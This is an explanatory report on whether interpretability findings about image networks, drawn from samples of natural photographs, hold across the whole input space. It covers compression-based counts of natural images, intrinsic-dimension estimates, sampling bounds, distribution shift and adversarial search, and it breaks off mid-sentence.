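# Do findings about natural images hold across the input space? The measure-zero objection to analysing trained networks on data samples

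## How small a part of all possible images are natural images?

The measure-zero objection is an argument against a common way of studying image-recognition networks. Researchers feed photographs through a trained network, record what happens inside it, and report a finding, such as that one part of the network responds to dog faces or that two networks process images in the same way. But the network accepts any grid of pixel values, and photographs are so small a part of those grids that, on one reading, they have zero volume. According to the objection, a finding based only on photographs describes the network on almost none of its inputs, so it can't be taken to describe the network as a whole. This report starts with the premise about size because arithmetic can settle most of it.

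### Networks and the photographs fed to them

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel of a colour image holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as "ship" and "frog", uses grids of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with 3,072 axes. The input space is the set of all such lists. A network that classifies these images is a function that takes any list in the input space, whether or not it came from a camera, and returns ten scores, one for each class.

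The function is a chain of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear step. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. In a convolutional network, "unit" can also mean a channel, where one small set of weights slides across the image and produces a map of activations. A layer's representation of an input is the list of all the activations that the input produces in that layer.

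To set the weights, a training program runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Accuracy on a separate test sample then shows how well the network does on images it wasn't trained on. Both samples are supposed to come from the same source, and the data distribution describes how likely different images are to appear in that source. For CIFAR-10, it gives frogs on leaves some probability and television static almost none.

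Most claims about the inside of a network, like claims about its accuracy, are based on a sample of inputs. Recording a unit's activation on 10,000 test photographs shows how the unit behaves on images from the same source. The sample contains nothing like off-distribution inputs such as static or a photograph with its pixels shuffled.

### Counting the images

A small colour image with 3,072 values of 8 bits each takes 24,576 bits, so there are 2^24,576, or about 10^7,398, different images of this size.

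Nobody can list all the natural images, meaning photographs of the kind found in training and test sets, but file compression offers a way to estimate their number. A lossless compressor replaces an image with a shorter string of bits from which a decoder recovers the image exactly, so different images need different strings. Suppose that photographs compress to h bits per pixel value on average. A typical photograph then takes 3,072 × h bits. There are only 2^(3,072 × h) strings of that length, so there cannot be many more typical photographs than that. Their share of the input space is therefore at most about 2^(−(8 − h) × 3,072). With h = 3, a convenient round figure, this is 2^−15,360, or roughly 10^−4,624.

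Measured values of h are lower than that. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) describes a compressor built from a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images. It reached 2.37 bits per value on CIFAR-10. At that rate there are about 10^2,192 typical photographs, and their share of all possible images is about 10^−5,206. FLIF, a conventional image format, needed 4.14 bits per value on the same photographs, which would put the share at 10^−3,570. The difference of some 1,600 orders of magnitude comes entirely from better compression. Further improvement can only lower the estimated share, because no lossless code can have an average length below the true information content of its source.

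The share also depends on the size of the pixel grid. Li and colleagues give bits per value at several resolutions for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For black-and-white images, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to return the probability density of any 64 × 64 image and estimated that about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible images are natural. The table lists this published estimate beside figures calculated from Li and colleagues' rates.

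| Images | Bits per value | Possible images | Typical natural images | Share | Rate or count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 2.37 | 10^7,398 | 10^2,192 | 10^−5,206 | Li and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32, colour | 3.32 | 10^7,398 | 10^3,070 | 10^−4,328 | Li and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64, grey | 4.20 | 10^9,860 | 10^5,180 | 10^−4,680 | Guth and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64, colour | 2.95 | 10^29,592 | 10^10,912 | 10^−18,680 | Li and colleagues |
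| ImageNet, 128 × 128, colour | 2.64 | 10^118,370 | 10^39,062 | 10^−79,308 | Li and colleagues |

The share shrinks as images get larger, because larger images have far more values and need fewer bits for each, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other more closely. *Large Language Model for Lossless Image Compression with Visual Prompts* (2025) lists 2.79 bits per value for the JPEG XL format on DIV2K, a set of high-resolution photographs. At that rate, a colour photograph of one million pixels would belong to a class that makes up about 10^−4,700,000 of all possible images of that size. Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, had already argued, without measurements, that natural images lie more densely among possible images at low resolution, because the number of valid images grows more slowly with resolution than the number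 of possible ones.

These exponents are less precise than they look. Guth and colleagues warn that choices such as how to shrink the images, or how to convert a continuous density into a discrete probability, can shift published rates by half a bit per value or more. A half-bit shift changes the CIFAR-10 exponent by about 460, which is an enormous factor but doesn't affect the argument.

A more serious weakness is the word "typical". Estimating the number of images from an average code length works well when all the likely images are about equally likely, as they are in simple statistical models of images. But Guth and colleagues found that the most probable of the 50,000 ImageNet test images had about 10^14,000 times the probability density of the least probable. Images of small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities, and images of dense texture had the lowest. A sample of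 50,000 can contain both kinds only if the textured images are more numerous by nearly the same factor. The figure of 10^5,180 is therefore a kind of average, and the number of possible photographs of gravel and foliage must be far higher.

A cruder bound does not need the assumption. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 2^L images can each have a probability of 2^−L or more. If the average code length is 2.37 bits per value, at least half of the photographs must have code lengths of at most twice that, 4.74 bits per value, since otherwise the average would be higher. At least half of all CIFAR-10-like photographs therefore fit inside a set whose share of the input space is about 10^−3,015. The exponent is two fifths smaller in magnitude than it was with the assumption, but the premise of the objection still holds.

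Who decides what is natural also makes little difference. Fan and Yezzi count an image as natural if it looks natural to a viewer, which includes many scenes that no dataset covers. Even if a broader definition admitted 10^1,000 times as many images, natural images would still make up only 10^−4,206 of all possible images at CIFAR-10 size.

By the same figures, there are something like 10^2,192 typical images of the kind found in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. The sample is therefore a vanishingly small part of the natural images as well as of all possible images, which the objection tends to overlook.

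### Where the phrase "measure zero" fails

Measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A line drawn across a plane has measure zero because it has no area. A one-metre piece of the line fits inside a strip w metres wide, which has an area of w square metres, and w can be as small as one likes. A dart that lands at random on the plane therefore has probability zero of hitting the line, although the line contains infinitely many points. In general, a smooth surface of d dimensions has measure zero in a space of N dimensions whenever d is smaller than N, even if the difference is only one, as with a surface of 3,071 dimensions in a space of 3,072.

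The set of natural images does not have measure zero if we count stored images. There are finitely many possible stored images, and a uniform random draw gives each one a probability of 2^−24,576, which is tiny but positive, so any set containing at least one image has positive measure. One can instead place the images in a continuous space, where a pixel may take any brightness between black and white, and measure volume there. But the complete grid of 8-bit images is then a finite set of points with no volume, so static has measure zero just as photographs do, and having measure zero does not distinguish natural images from any other stored images.

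Even if pixel values were continuous, as the light that falls on a sensor nearly is, camera noise would give the set of natural images a volume above zero. Two exposures of a motionless scene differ slightly and more or less independently at every pixel, so one scene produces a cloud of images that extends in all 3,072 directions and therefore has volume. Even if noise could only leave each value of one small photograph unchanged or move it one grey level up or down, it could produce 3^3,072 different images, about 10^1,466. Guth and colleagues also estimated a volume above zero for natural images, but this is weak evidence, since their network gives every image some density by construction and could not have returned zero.

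The claim that natural images have measure zero is therefore literally true only if pixel values are continuous and photographs lie exactly on a surface with no thickness. The difference between zero and very small has no practical effect for anyone who draws images at random, because an event with a probability of 10^−5,206 will never happen. But it matters in a proof, because a theorem that holds "except on a set of measure zero" does not justify ignoring a set that is merely very small.

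### The manifold hypothesis and the dimension of images

The idea of a thin surface comes from the manifold hypothesis. A manifold is a shape that looks flat in close-up and has a definite number of dimensions. A thread has one and a sheet of paper has two, however they are curled. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) states the hypothesis as the claim that high-dimensional data of interest often lies on low-dimensional manifolds inside the larger space. For images, this is called the data manifold. The intrinsic dimension at a given image is the dimension of the manifold it lies on, or loosely the number of independent ways the image can vary and still be an image of that sort. In the paper's cartoon of handwritten digits, a 1 can vary in tilt, while an 8 can vary in both tilt and proportions, so the 8s need one more dimension.

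*Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) gives a physical reason to expect something like this, based on degrees of freedom: a natural scene changes when objects move or the light comes from a different direction, but individual pixels cannot vary freely. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call the hypothesis controversial and repeat two arguments for it from the textbook *Deep Learning*. The first is that every natural image can be turned into similar natural images by changing its contrast or brightness. The second is that random pixels almost never form a meaningful picture.

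Neither argument shows that natural images lie on a manifold. Meaningful pictures are rare among random ones, so natural images are few, but a small region with full dimension would be just as rare. Natural images also have natural relatives, so some directions stay inside the set, but this doesn't show how quickly the other directions lead out of it.

Pope and colleagues went on to measure the dimension. Their method uses the way in which neighbours accumulate around a point. On a line, a ball of twice the radius contains twice as many sample points, on a sheet four times as many, and in d dimensions 2^d times as many. For an image x, let T_j be the distance to its j-th nearest neighbour in the dataset. The estimate at x is

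d(x) = 1 / [ (1/(k − 1)) × Σ ln(T_k / T_j) ], with the sum running over j = 1, …, k − 1.

If the k nearest neighbours all lie at almost the same distance, the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. Pope and colleagues averaged the inverse of this estimate over the dataset, inverted the result, and repeated the calculation with k from 3 to 20. They estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, although each ImageNet image holds 150,528 values.

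Pope and colleagues' own checks give reason to doubt these figures, which, if sound, would make the data manifold almost simple enough to understand. They used an image generator that turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture, and they let only some of the numbers vary while holding the rest at zero, so the dimension of the resulting set of pictures could be no higher than the number left free. With 10 free numbers, pictures of basenji dogs gave estimates close to 10. With 64 free numbers and 10,000 pictures, the estimates ranged from 20 to 32 depending on k, and they were practically the same with all 128 free. The generator may account for part of this shortfall, because it need not make full use of its 128 numbers.

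Pope and colleagues added random noise with 2,560 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, which guarantees a true dimension of at least 2,560. Their estimates were only 136 to 197 for k between 3 and 5. They attributed the underestimate to too few samples. In a space of many dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away, and their distances reflect the spread of the whole dataset more than the shape of the surface nearby. Other estimators are no more reliable. Three of them gave 7, 11 and 96 for CIFAR-10, and the one that gave 11 also gave a higher dimension for the MNIST digits than for the photographs of CIFAR-100.

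Newer estimators do not use neighbours. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) uses the fact that, for an image with a trace of noise, a diffusion model's output gives a direction back towards the data manifold, at right angles to it. The method collects many such directions around one image, counts how many are independent, and subtracts that count from the number of pixels to get the manifold's dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this approach and reports a dimension of 66 for the digit 1 in MNIST and 152 for the digit 9, out of 784 pixels. These estimates are about ten times what Pope and colleagues obtained for the digits. The 2025 paper also describes earlier maximum-likelihood estimates for image datasets as severe underestimates.

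The newer estimates also have problems. Researchers must decide when a direction is weak enough to ignore, and *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses a softened version of the count because trained diffusion models can be unstable. Kamkari and colleagues found that their faster estimator gives different values for natural images when the network architecture changes. They present it as a way to compare the complexity of images, and treat the true dimension of natural images as unknown.

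There may also be no single number to find. Guth and colleagues define an effective dimension that depends on the image and on the scale. It is the squared error that remains after the best possible denoiser cleans an image with added noise of variance t, divided by t. The denoiser removes noise that leads away from plausible images but cannot remove noise that leads from one plausible image to another, so the quotient measures the number of these plausible directions. For 64 × 64 grey images, the effective dimension covered almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096 over a wide span of noise levels, up to about 25 grey levels. Simple pictures on plain backgrounds had few dimensions, and dense textures had nearly all 4,096. Guth and colleagues conclude that the result challenges simple versions of the manifold hypothesis. They do not prove that their network's densities are right, but two networks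 trained on separate sets of 100,000 images assigned almost identical probabilities to each image, which rules out chance but not a shared bias.

The low estimates also look odd beside the compression figures. A CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 7,280 bits at Li and colleagues' rate. If 26 coordinates were enough to specify it exactly, each would have to carry 280 bits, whereas 8 bits are enough to record the brightness of a pixel. Most of what a compressor has to store must therefore lie outside any 26-dimensional surface, in fine texture and noise. (Noise that changed each value by −1, 0 or +1 grey levels with equal probability would alone account for 1.58 of the 2.37 bits per value, though real noise is less regular.) A surface of a few dozen dimensions might describe the coarse variation between photographs, but it falls far short of describing them pixel by pixel.

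Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), reaches a similar verdict with no measurement at all. He considers the proposal that one need understand a network only on the data manifold, an approach in which he says he was once quite invested, and replies that for vision the manifold must still be very high-dimensional. Take any photograph and let an arbitrary object enter from any side of the frame. The picture remains natural throughout, and every choice of object and side gives another direction in which to move. (His own answer is to read the network's parameters instead.)

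Neighbour-based estimates could hardly detect the directions Olah has in mind. The dataset would have to contain pairs of photographs that are identical except for a bicycle wheel at the left edge, and the nearest neighbour of a CIFAR-10 image is usually a different scene. One could answer that Olah's paths need not form a single smooth surface. Fan and Yezzi picture natural images as many separate clusters, each with its own manifold, and doubt that two images of the same class always connect through natural ones. Guth and colleagues' densities suggest that they do, at least if washed-out pictures count as natural. Lowering a photograph's contrast raised its probability, so a path of probable images connects any two photographs by way of a plain grey image.

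A surface has measure zero in the input space whether it has 43 dimensions or 100,000, but the dimension affects how thoroughly a sample covers the manifold. A grid with ten evenly spaced steps along each of 43 directions has 10^43 points, while ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs. Using Olah's dimensions instead of Pope and colleagues' makes the coverage even thinner.

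### What a typical point of the input space looks like

Almost all possible images have nearly the same mean brightness. If each of the 3,072 values is drawn at random, with every number from 0 to 255 equally likely, a single value has a mean of 127.5 and a standard deviation of about 74. The image's mean brightness is the average of all 3,072 values, so its standard deviation is 74/√3,072, or about 1.3. About 99.7% of random images therefore have a mean brightness between 123.5 and 131.5. A mean below 100, which is not unusual for an indoor photograph, occurs less than once in 10^30 draws.

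Other properties vary just as little between random images. Neighbouring values differ by 85 grey levels on average, whereas in a photograph they mostly differ by a few. The root-mean-square distance between any two random images is almost always within one per cent of 104 grey levels per value. Such an image looks like coloured static up close, but it looks flat grey from across the room because averaging over a block of 8 by 8 pixels reduces the standard deviation in each colour to about 9. A viewer would struggle to tell the images from a million random draws apart.

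Almost all possible images also cannot be compressed, because there are far fewer short strings than images. Under any given code, fewer than one image in 10^924 can fit into 7 bits per value. A compressor can shrink photographs to a third of their size because they have structure that almost all images in the input space lack.

Static is therefore easy to recognise. Li and colleagues tabulate how well various density models separate CIFAR-10 photographs from other inputs, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is a completely reversed ranking. All of the models score between 0.95 and 1.0 on uniform noise. However, a model can also rate an input as highly probable when it is unlike any photograph in the dataset. Two of the older models score 0.0 on images of one flat colour, meaning they ranked these images as more photograph-like than the photographs. Guth and colleagues' network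 also gives plain grey a higher density than any of their example photographs, though it gives static a lower density than all of them.

Flat images, line drawings, printed text and slightly altered photographs are, like photographs themselves, extremely rare among random images. By volume, almost all of the input space outside photographs is static. Testing a network on randomly drawn inputs therefore tests it only on static, and researchers have to make any other kind of off-distribution input deliberately.

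## Does the smallness of the sample undermine what is concluded from it?

Natural images fill almost none of the input space, but this alone doesn't discredit a finding based on them. The objection also needs a premise about training and a premise about what it takes to describe a network:

1. Researchers base a finding about a network on a sample of natural images.
2. Natural images make up a vanishingly small share of the input space.
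3. Training hardly constrains what the network does on other inputs, so its behaviour on natural images is no evidence of its behaviour elsewhere.
4. A finding describes the network as a whole only if it holds for almost all inputs.
5. Therefore, the sample gives no reason to think that the finding describes the network as a whole.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. "Measure-zero objection" is a convenient label for this argument, not an established name. The works closest to it mostly argue for the premise about training.

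### Does training constrain the rest of the input space?

The case for that premise starts from the formula for the training error. Fan and Yezzi write it as the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the right answers:

error = (1/m) × Σ (h(x_i) − y_i)², with the sum running over i = 1, …, m

Here h is the network, x_i is a training image and y_i is the right answer for it. The formula depends only on the network's outputs on the m training images, so two networks that agree on those images have the same error however much they differ elsewhere. Fan and Yezzi conclude that a learned function may be valid only locally, around its training data. They illustrate this with a step function that equals 0 up to 0.5 and 1 above it. They fitted one curve to 40,000 points between 0.4 and 0.6, and another to 40,000 points from the two ends, below 0.1 and above 0.9. The two curves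 had different shapes. The points from the two ends would be the same wherever the jump was between 0.1 and 0.9.

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) reached a similar view in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. They were trying to explain adversarial examples, which are photographs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough that a network misclassifies them. They suppose that natural images lie in or near a lower-dimensional "data subspace" and that adversarial examples lie outside it, where the training objective is "essentially agnostic" to the network's behaviour. They add that even an endlessly growing training set might not help if all of it stayed within the subspace. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a reason specific to classifiers. Without a "none of these" class, training does not constrain a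 classifier's output on images that belong to no class.

A simple network shows how this can happen. Take a single unit without a ReLU, whose output is the weighted sum w·x, and suppose that all the training images lie in a flat subspace. For each training image, gradient descent adds a multiple of that image to the weights, so every change to w lies within the subspace. The part of w perpendicular to the subspace keeps the random value it had before training. Altering an image in a perpendicular direction therefore changes the output at a rate that training never affected.

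The same unit also shows that a small sample can be enough. A linear function of 3,072 values, plus a constant, has 3,073 unknowns. If the images do not all lie in a lower-dimensional flat subspace, the function's outputs on 3,073 suitably chosen images determine its output on every other image, including static, even though those 3,073 points have measure zero. A small sample is therefore harmless when the function has little freedom to behave differently in different parts of the input space, but a deep network has far more of that freedom than a single weighted sum.

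The premise about training is right that training error, almost by definition, doesn't depend on how a network behaves in most of the input space. But behaviour on photographs can still be evidence about behaviour elsewhere, because the same weights process both, though how much carries over has to be measured. Dziugaite and colleagues themselves attribute the success of networks partly to strong inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some functions over others that fit the data equally well. They warn that these biases can also produce confident predictions where there are no data.

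### Claims about photographs, about all inputs and about mechanism

Researchers who call a unit a dog-face unit might mean that, among photographs like those in ImageNet, at least 95% of the ones that strongly activate it show dog faces. The measure-zero objection doesn't apply to this claim, because it is about the unit's behaviour on the data distribution rather than the network's behaviour across the whole input space.

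They might instead mean that only dog faces activate the unit strongly, whatever the input. One piece of static that strongly activates it would refute this claim, and no number of photographs could establish it. The objection applies here in full, even without the premise about "almost all" inputs, because a universal claim has to hold for every input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe the same asymmetry for explanations of language models. One common test checks whether similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations. A single failure disproves an explanation method, but proving one correct would require testing a very large number of inputs or even the entire input space.

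Or they might mean that the unit adds up signals from a snout unit and an ear unit in the layer below. This is a claim about mechanism, and the objection applies to only part of it. The weights that connect the three units are the same for every input, so a correct statement about the weights holds for static as well as for photographs. Olah uses this fact to answer the concern about the size of the input space. He compares a network to a compiled computer program, which a programmer can understand without going through its possible inputs, because the code is a finite description of how the program handles all of them. But Olah also points out that a weight only has a meaning once one understands the activations it connects. Researchers usually arrive at names such as "snout unit" by looking at photographs, so the names may be wrong for other inputs.

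A sample of photographs can also mislead researchers about how a network processes photographs. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay on methods that look for structure in activations, argues that relationships in the data will show up in the activations whether or not the network uses them. For example, neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to be equally bright, so two first-layer units that respond to brightness in neighbouring patches will have correlated activations on photographs, even in an untrained network. The correlation disappears on static if the patches do not overlap. It comes from the photographs, but a researcher could mistake it for part of the network's mechanism. Off-distribution inputs can expose this kind of mistake, so they are useful even to someone who only wants to know how the network processes photographs.

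In an experiment in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers trained a small ReLU network with 256 hidden units and 8 outputs. They then took the network's activations on familiar inputs and fitted a sparse autoencoder to them, which is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. As they gradually rotated and rescaled the way the inputs varied, the autoencoder's reconstruction error rose, and so did the paper's measure of how unfaithful the explanation was. An explainer that adapted to the new inputs kept the unfaithfulness near zero. The first network's weights stayed the same throughout, so the error grew because the autoencoder's description of that network suited only the original inputs. This was a toy network with artificial shifts, so the size of the effect can't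 be carried over to image networks.

### What a sample of photographs can establish

Suppose researchers claim that every photograph that activates a unit above some threshold shows a dog face. They draw n photographs at random from a source and find no exception. If exceptions made up a share p of the source, the probability of drawing none would be (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the exception rate is below 3/n, which is 0.006% for 50,000 photographs.

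The number of possible images doesn't appear in this calculation. A random sample of 50,000 is as informative about a source with 10^2,192 possible photographs as about one with a billion, for the same reason that an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. Exceptions in the sample raise the 95% limit only gradually, to about 4.7/n with one exception and about 10.5/n with five.

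But the calculation requires a random sample and a claim that the researchers fixed before looking at the sample. Researchers often look at the few photographs that activate a unit most strongly and then name the unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuitions built from individual examples, and that this has in some cases caused illusory progress. Nine photographs chosen for their high activations are not a random sample, and even nine random ones without an exception would only put the exception rate below about 28%.

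A low exception rate also leaves room for many exceptions. If all typical CIFAR-10 photographs were equally likely, 0.006% of them would still be about 10^2,188 images. Exceptions can exist even when a huge sample contains none, as in an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that Davis (2024) describes in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres had many dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million, which puts the error rate below 3 in 10 million. However, the architecture made the boundary between the two classes an ellipsoid, and most of its axes were shorter than 1 or longer than 1.3. This shape shows that the boundary cut through the spheres and that the network misclassified the points beyond the cut.

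All these limits apply only to the distribution that supplied the sample. Call it P, and suppose that someone wants to apply the finding to images from another distribution, Q. Let E be the set of exceptions, and let M be the largest value that the ratio Q(x)/P(x) takes for any image x. Then

Q(E) = Σ Q(x) = Σ [Q(x)/P(x)] × P(x) ≤ M × P(E), with both sums running over the images in E.

The exception rate under Q is at most M times the rate under P. Suppose 1% of the photographs in P were taken at night and Q consists of only these night photographs. Each is 100 times as likely under Q as under P, so M is 100, and an upper limit of 0.006% on the exception rate under P becomes 0.6% under Q. The bound can't be tighter because all the exceptions might be night photographs.

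If Q contains images that P never produces, the ratio's denominator is zero for those images, so M is infinite and we can't conclude anything about the exception rate under Q. In practice, this happens when Q consists of uniformly random images. When only part of Q is rare or absent under P, a version of the bound still holds. For any chosen M, the exception rate under Q is at most M × P(E) plus the share of Q on which the ratio exceeds M. If 2% of a phone's pictures are of a kind that P almost never produces, and the ratio is at most 100 for the rest, the limit is 0.6% + 2% = 2.6%.

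For images, M easily becomes too large to be useful. Suppose the 3,072 values of a small image were independent and Q made one particular brightness 1% more likely for each. An image with that brightness everywhere would have a ratio of 1.01^3,072, or about 2 × 10^13. Real pixel values are not independent, but small differences across an image still multiply, so a slightly different camera could make M that large even if the network processed both cameras' pictures the same way. The bound works best when Q changes only how often broad categories of photograph occur.

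Researchers can't confirm from samples that Q, the distribution of the new inputs, is the same as P, the old distribution. As *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) explains for language models, statistical tests start by assuming that the two are the same. They can reject that assumption but can't prove it.

Even a mild shift can change the result of a comparison. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) splits Adult, a collection of census records, into two populations, putting each positive example in the first with probability 0.75 and each negative example with probability 0.25. No record can become more than three times as likely as before under this split, so M is at most 3. The paper then measures the consistency of four explanation methods, which is roughly how often records with the same explanation also get the same prediction. Anchors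 scores highest in one population, with 0.934, and SHAP scores highest in the other, with 0.885. A researcher who had sampled only one population would therefore have recommended a method that was not the most consistent in the other.

### Which inputs should count?

The premise that a finding must hold for "almost all" inputs depends on how one measures sets of images. The objection uses volume, which gives every grid of pixel values equal weight. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2015), which uses volume throughout, calls it the standard and, in a sense, the most natural measure for sets in ordinary space. But the axes of the input space are a convention of image files. A comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay about whether different learners arrive at the same concepts, makes the related point that colours that cluster tightly when described by red, green and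 blue often don't when described by hue, saturation and lightness.

The choice of scale matters greatly for whole images. The light that a screen emits grows roughly with the 2.2nd power of the stored pixel value. Drawing stored values uniformly almost always gives a small image a mean stored value near 127.5. Drawing amounts of light uniformly and converting them to stored values almost always gives a mean within a few levels of 175. Each procedure is uniform on its own scale, but in practice neither would ever produce an image typical of the other. A set that contains almost all images by one measure can therefore contain almost none by the other.

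Camera noise gives the set of natural images some volume, so its share of the input space depends on the probability distribution used to measure it. If the set had zero volume, its share would be zero under every distribution that has a density, and the choice among them wouldn't matter. Because the choice does matter, the objection needs a reason to weight all pixel values equally, and the format in which images are stored doesn't provide one.

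The data distribution is not naturally privileged either. It reflects which websites a dataset's collectors searched and which pictures they threw out. One can defend it on the grounds that the network's users will submit similar pictures, but that prediction may be wrong.

A second problem with weighing inputs by volume is that almost all of them are static. Almost every string of characters is an invalid program, so by the same standard we would have to describe a compiler as printing error messages rather than translating programs into machine code. Likewise, a finding about dog faces is no less true of an image network because it fails on static. Image networks may also handle static differently from photographs. *Readout Representation* (2025) measured how redundantly a network called VGG19 represents an image, and found that noise images scored zero in every layer while photographs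 scored higher.

This is a good answer to someone who demands that findings hold on static, but it doesn't help with line drawings, printed text or edited photographs, which neither random draws nor a typical set of photographs would test. The objection is stronger if its supporter drops "almost all" and names the inputs that matter. It then amounts to the case of the ratio bound where M is infinite, and requires no calculation about volume.

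Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the demand that an explanation hold everywhere. They consider it unproductive to keep refuting explanation methods with counterexamples, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and so must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They propose grading explanations instead, for instance by how faithful they are in a particular region of the input space or on a single input. Their argument doesn't cover every case, because a short description can be exact if the network computes something simple. It does apply to a label such as "dog-face unit", which is plainly an approximation. But accepting their proposal means conceding a good deal to the objection, since a finding would then be incomplete without a stated region.

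### How far continuity and architecture carry a finding

A network made of weighted sums and ReLUs is continuous, and there is a number L such that a unit's activation changes by at most L times the distance between two images. If a photograph activates the unit above a threshold by a margin m, every image less than m/L away also activates it above the threshold. Those images fill a ball with positive volume, so in this strict sense even one photograph supports a conclusion about a set whose measure is above zero.

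The ball can be very small, though. Dziugaite and colleagues took a photograph of an agama lizard that the OverFeat network had labelled correctly with a probability of 0.99. They changed each pixel value by at most about one grey level, in a direction chosen to raise the error. The probability of "agama" fell to 0.00006, and that of "rock crab" rose to 0.93. Across the ImageNet validation photographs, the same method reduced the average probability of the network's original label from about 0.6 to below 0.15.

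If each of the 146,523 values in such an image runs from 0 to 1, the altered image is at most √146,523/255, or about 1.5, away from the original. Davis puts the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs of nearly the same size at about 130. So continuity can guarantee the agama's label for at most about 1% of the distance to another photograph. A ball with a radius of 1.5 fills less than about 10^−262,000 of the input space, and a million such balls would raise the exponent by only 6.

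A weaker conclusion, about most images rather than all, can hold farther from a photograph. Dziugaite and colleagues note that networks are fairly resistant to random changes, so most images at some larger distance may keep the photograph's label even though a few nearby ones don't. But "most" again assumes some way of choosing the changes.

A network's architecture and weights can support claims that hold for every possible image, however far it is from the sample. If a ReLU unit receives only values of zero or more, and its weights and bias are all negative, its activation is zero for any image. A convolutional channel that detects vertical edges near the top left corner also detects them near the bottom right, because it applies the same weights at every position. The response of a first-layer unit to any image follows exactly from a few weights. Establishing these facts requires no sample.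 But they are usually much less interesting than a claim about dog faces, because a deep unit's response depends on many layers of weights and rarely reduces to such a short rule.

### When a search picks the inputs

The inputs discussed so far come from a fixed distribution, whether photographs or static, but Davis considers inputs found by a search. He imagines an AI system that uses a learned function to judge whether an action looks good. The function may be right almost every time on natural inputs, but he argues that it isn't safe to guide an enormous search with it, because the search may find highly optimised, unnatural inputs on which the function behaves very differently. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a similar argument about image classifiers, whose concepts agree with human ones on natural images but diverge quickly when someone optimises an image to get the strongest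 possible "apple" response from the network.

The 3/n rule shows how quickly the assurance from a sample can weaken when a program searches for high-scoring images. Suppose a program draws k photographs from the original source and keeps the one that a network scores as most dog-like. If the exception rate is p, the probability that the k photographs include an exception is at most k × p. When exceptions are images that the network scores too highly, the program will tend to pick one whenever it is there. If p is 0.006%, a search through 100 photographs returns an exception at most 0.6% of the time, but for a search through 17,000 the limit reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. In general, a test that finds no exceptions in n photographs gives no guarantee for a search through n/3 photographs from the same source.

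This program at least stays among natural images. A gradient search, which changes the pixels step by step to raise the score, doesn't draw from the source and can soon reach images that the source would never produce, where M is infinite. Their negligible share of the input space doesn't make the search unlikely to reach them, because it doesn't choose at random.

How much this matters depends on how the finding is used. Someone who wants to know how a network sorts the pictures from a fixed camera can ignore failures found by searching for them, unless an attacker has access to the scene. Davis gives two reasons why failures on specially constructed images matter. The first is that many applications have to handle inputs from people who may not be trustworthy. The second is that a network that accepts many obvious non-birds and rejects many obvious birds has learned something other than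 how to recognise birds, even if nobody ever shows it those images. This second reason treats "the network recognises birds" as a claim about all inputs, or about mechanism, and accuracy on photographs can't establish either.

By that standard, people might not recognise birds either. Davis also describes experiments by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who altered photographs to change the decisions of networks trained to resist such alterations. The altered images, at distances of up to 30 from the originals, also changed what people reported seeing when shown the images for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of size 30 had no such effect. Whether a search can find exceptions is therefore a poor test of a description. The distance at which it finds them is more informative. For example, the agama image was classified as a rock crab after a change of no more than 1.5.

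## How does a trained network behave far from its training data?

Training images can affect a network's outputs on other inputs only through the weights. How far that influence reaches depends on how training changes the weights, and we can work this out exactly for the first layer.

### What gradient descent does to the first layer

A first-layer unit computes a total z = w·x + b, where x is the image, w is the unit's list of weights and b is its constant, known as the bias. For training image x_i, let δ_i be the rate at which the error rises when z rises. Since z changes with w at the rate x_i, the chain rule gives δ_i × x_i as the gradient of the error on that image. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the weights by

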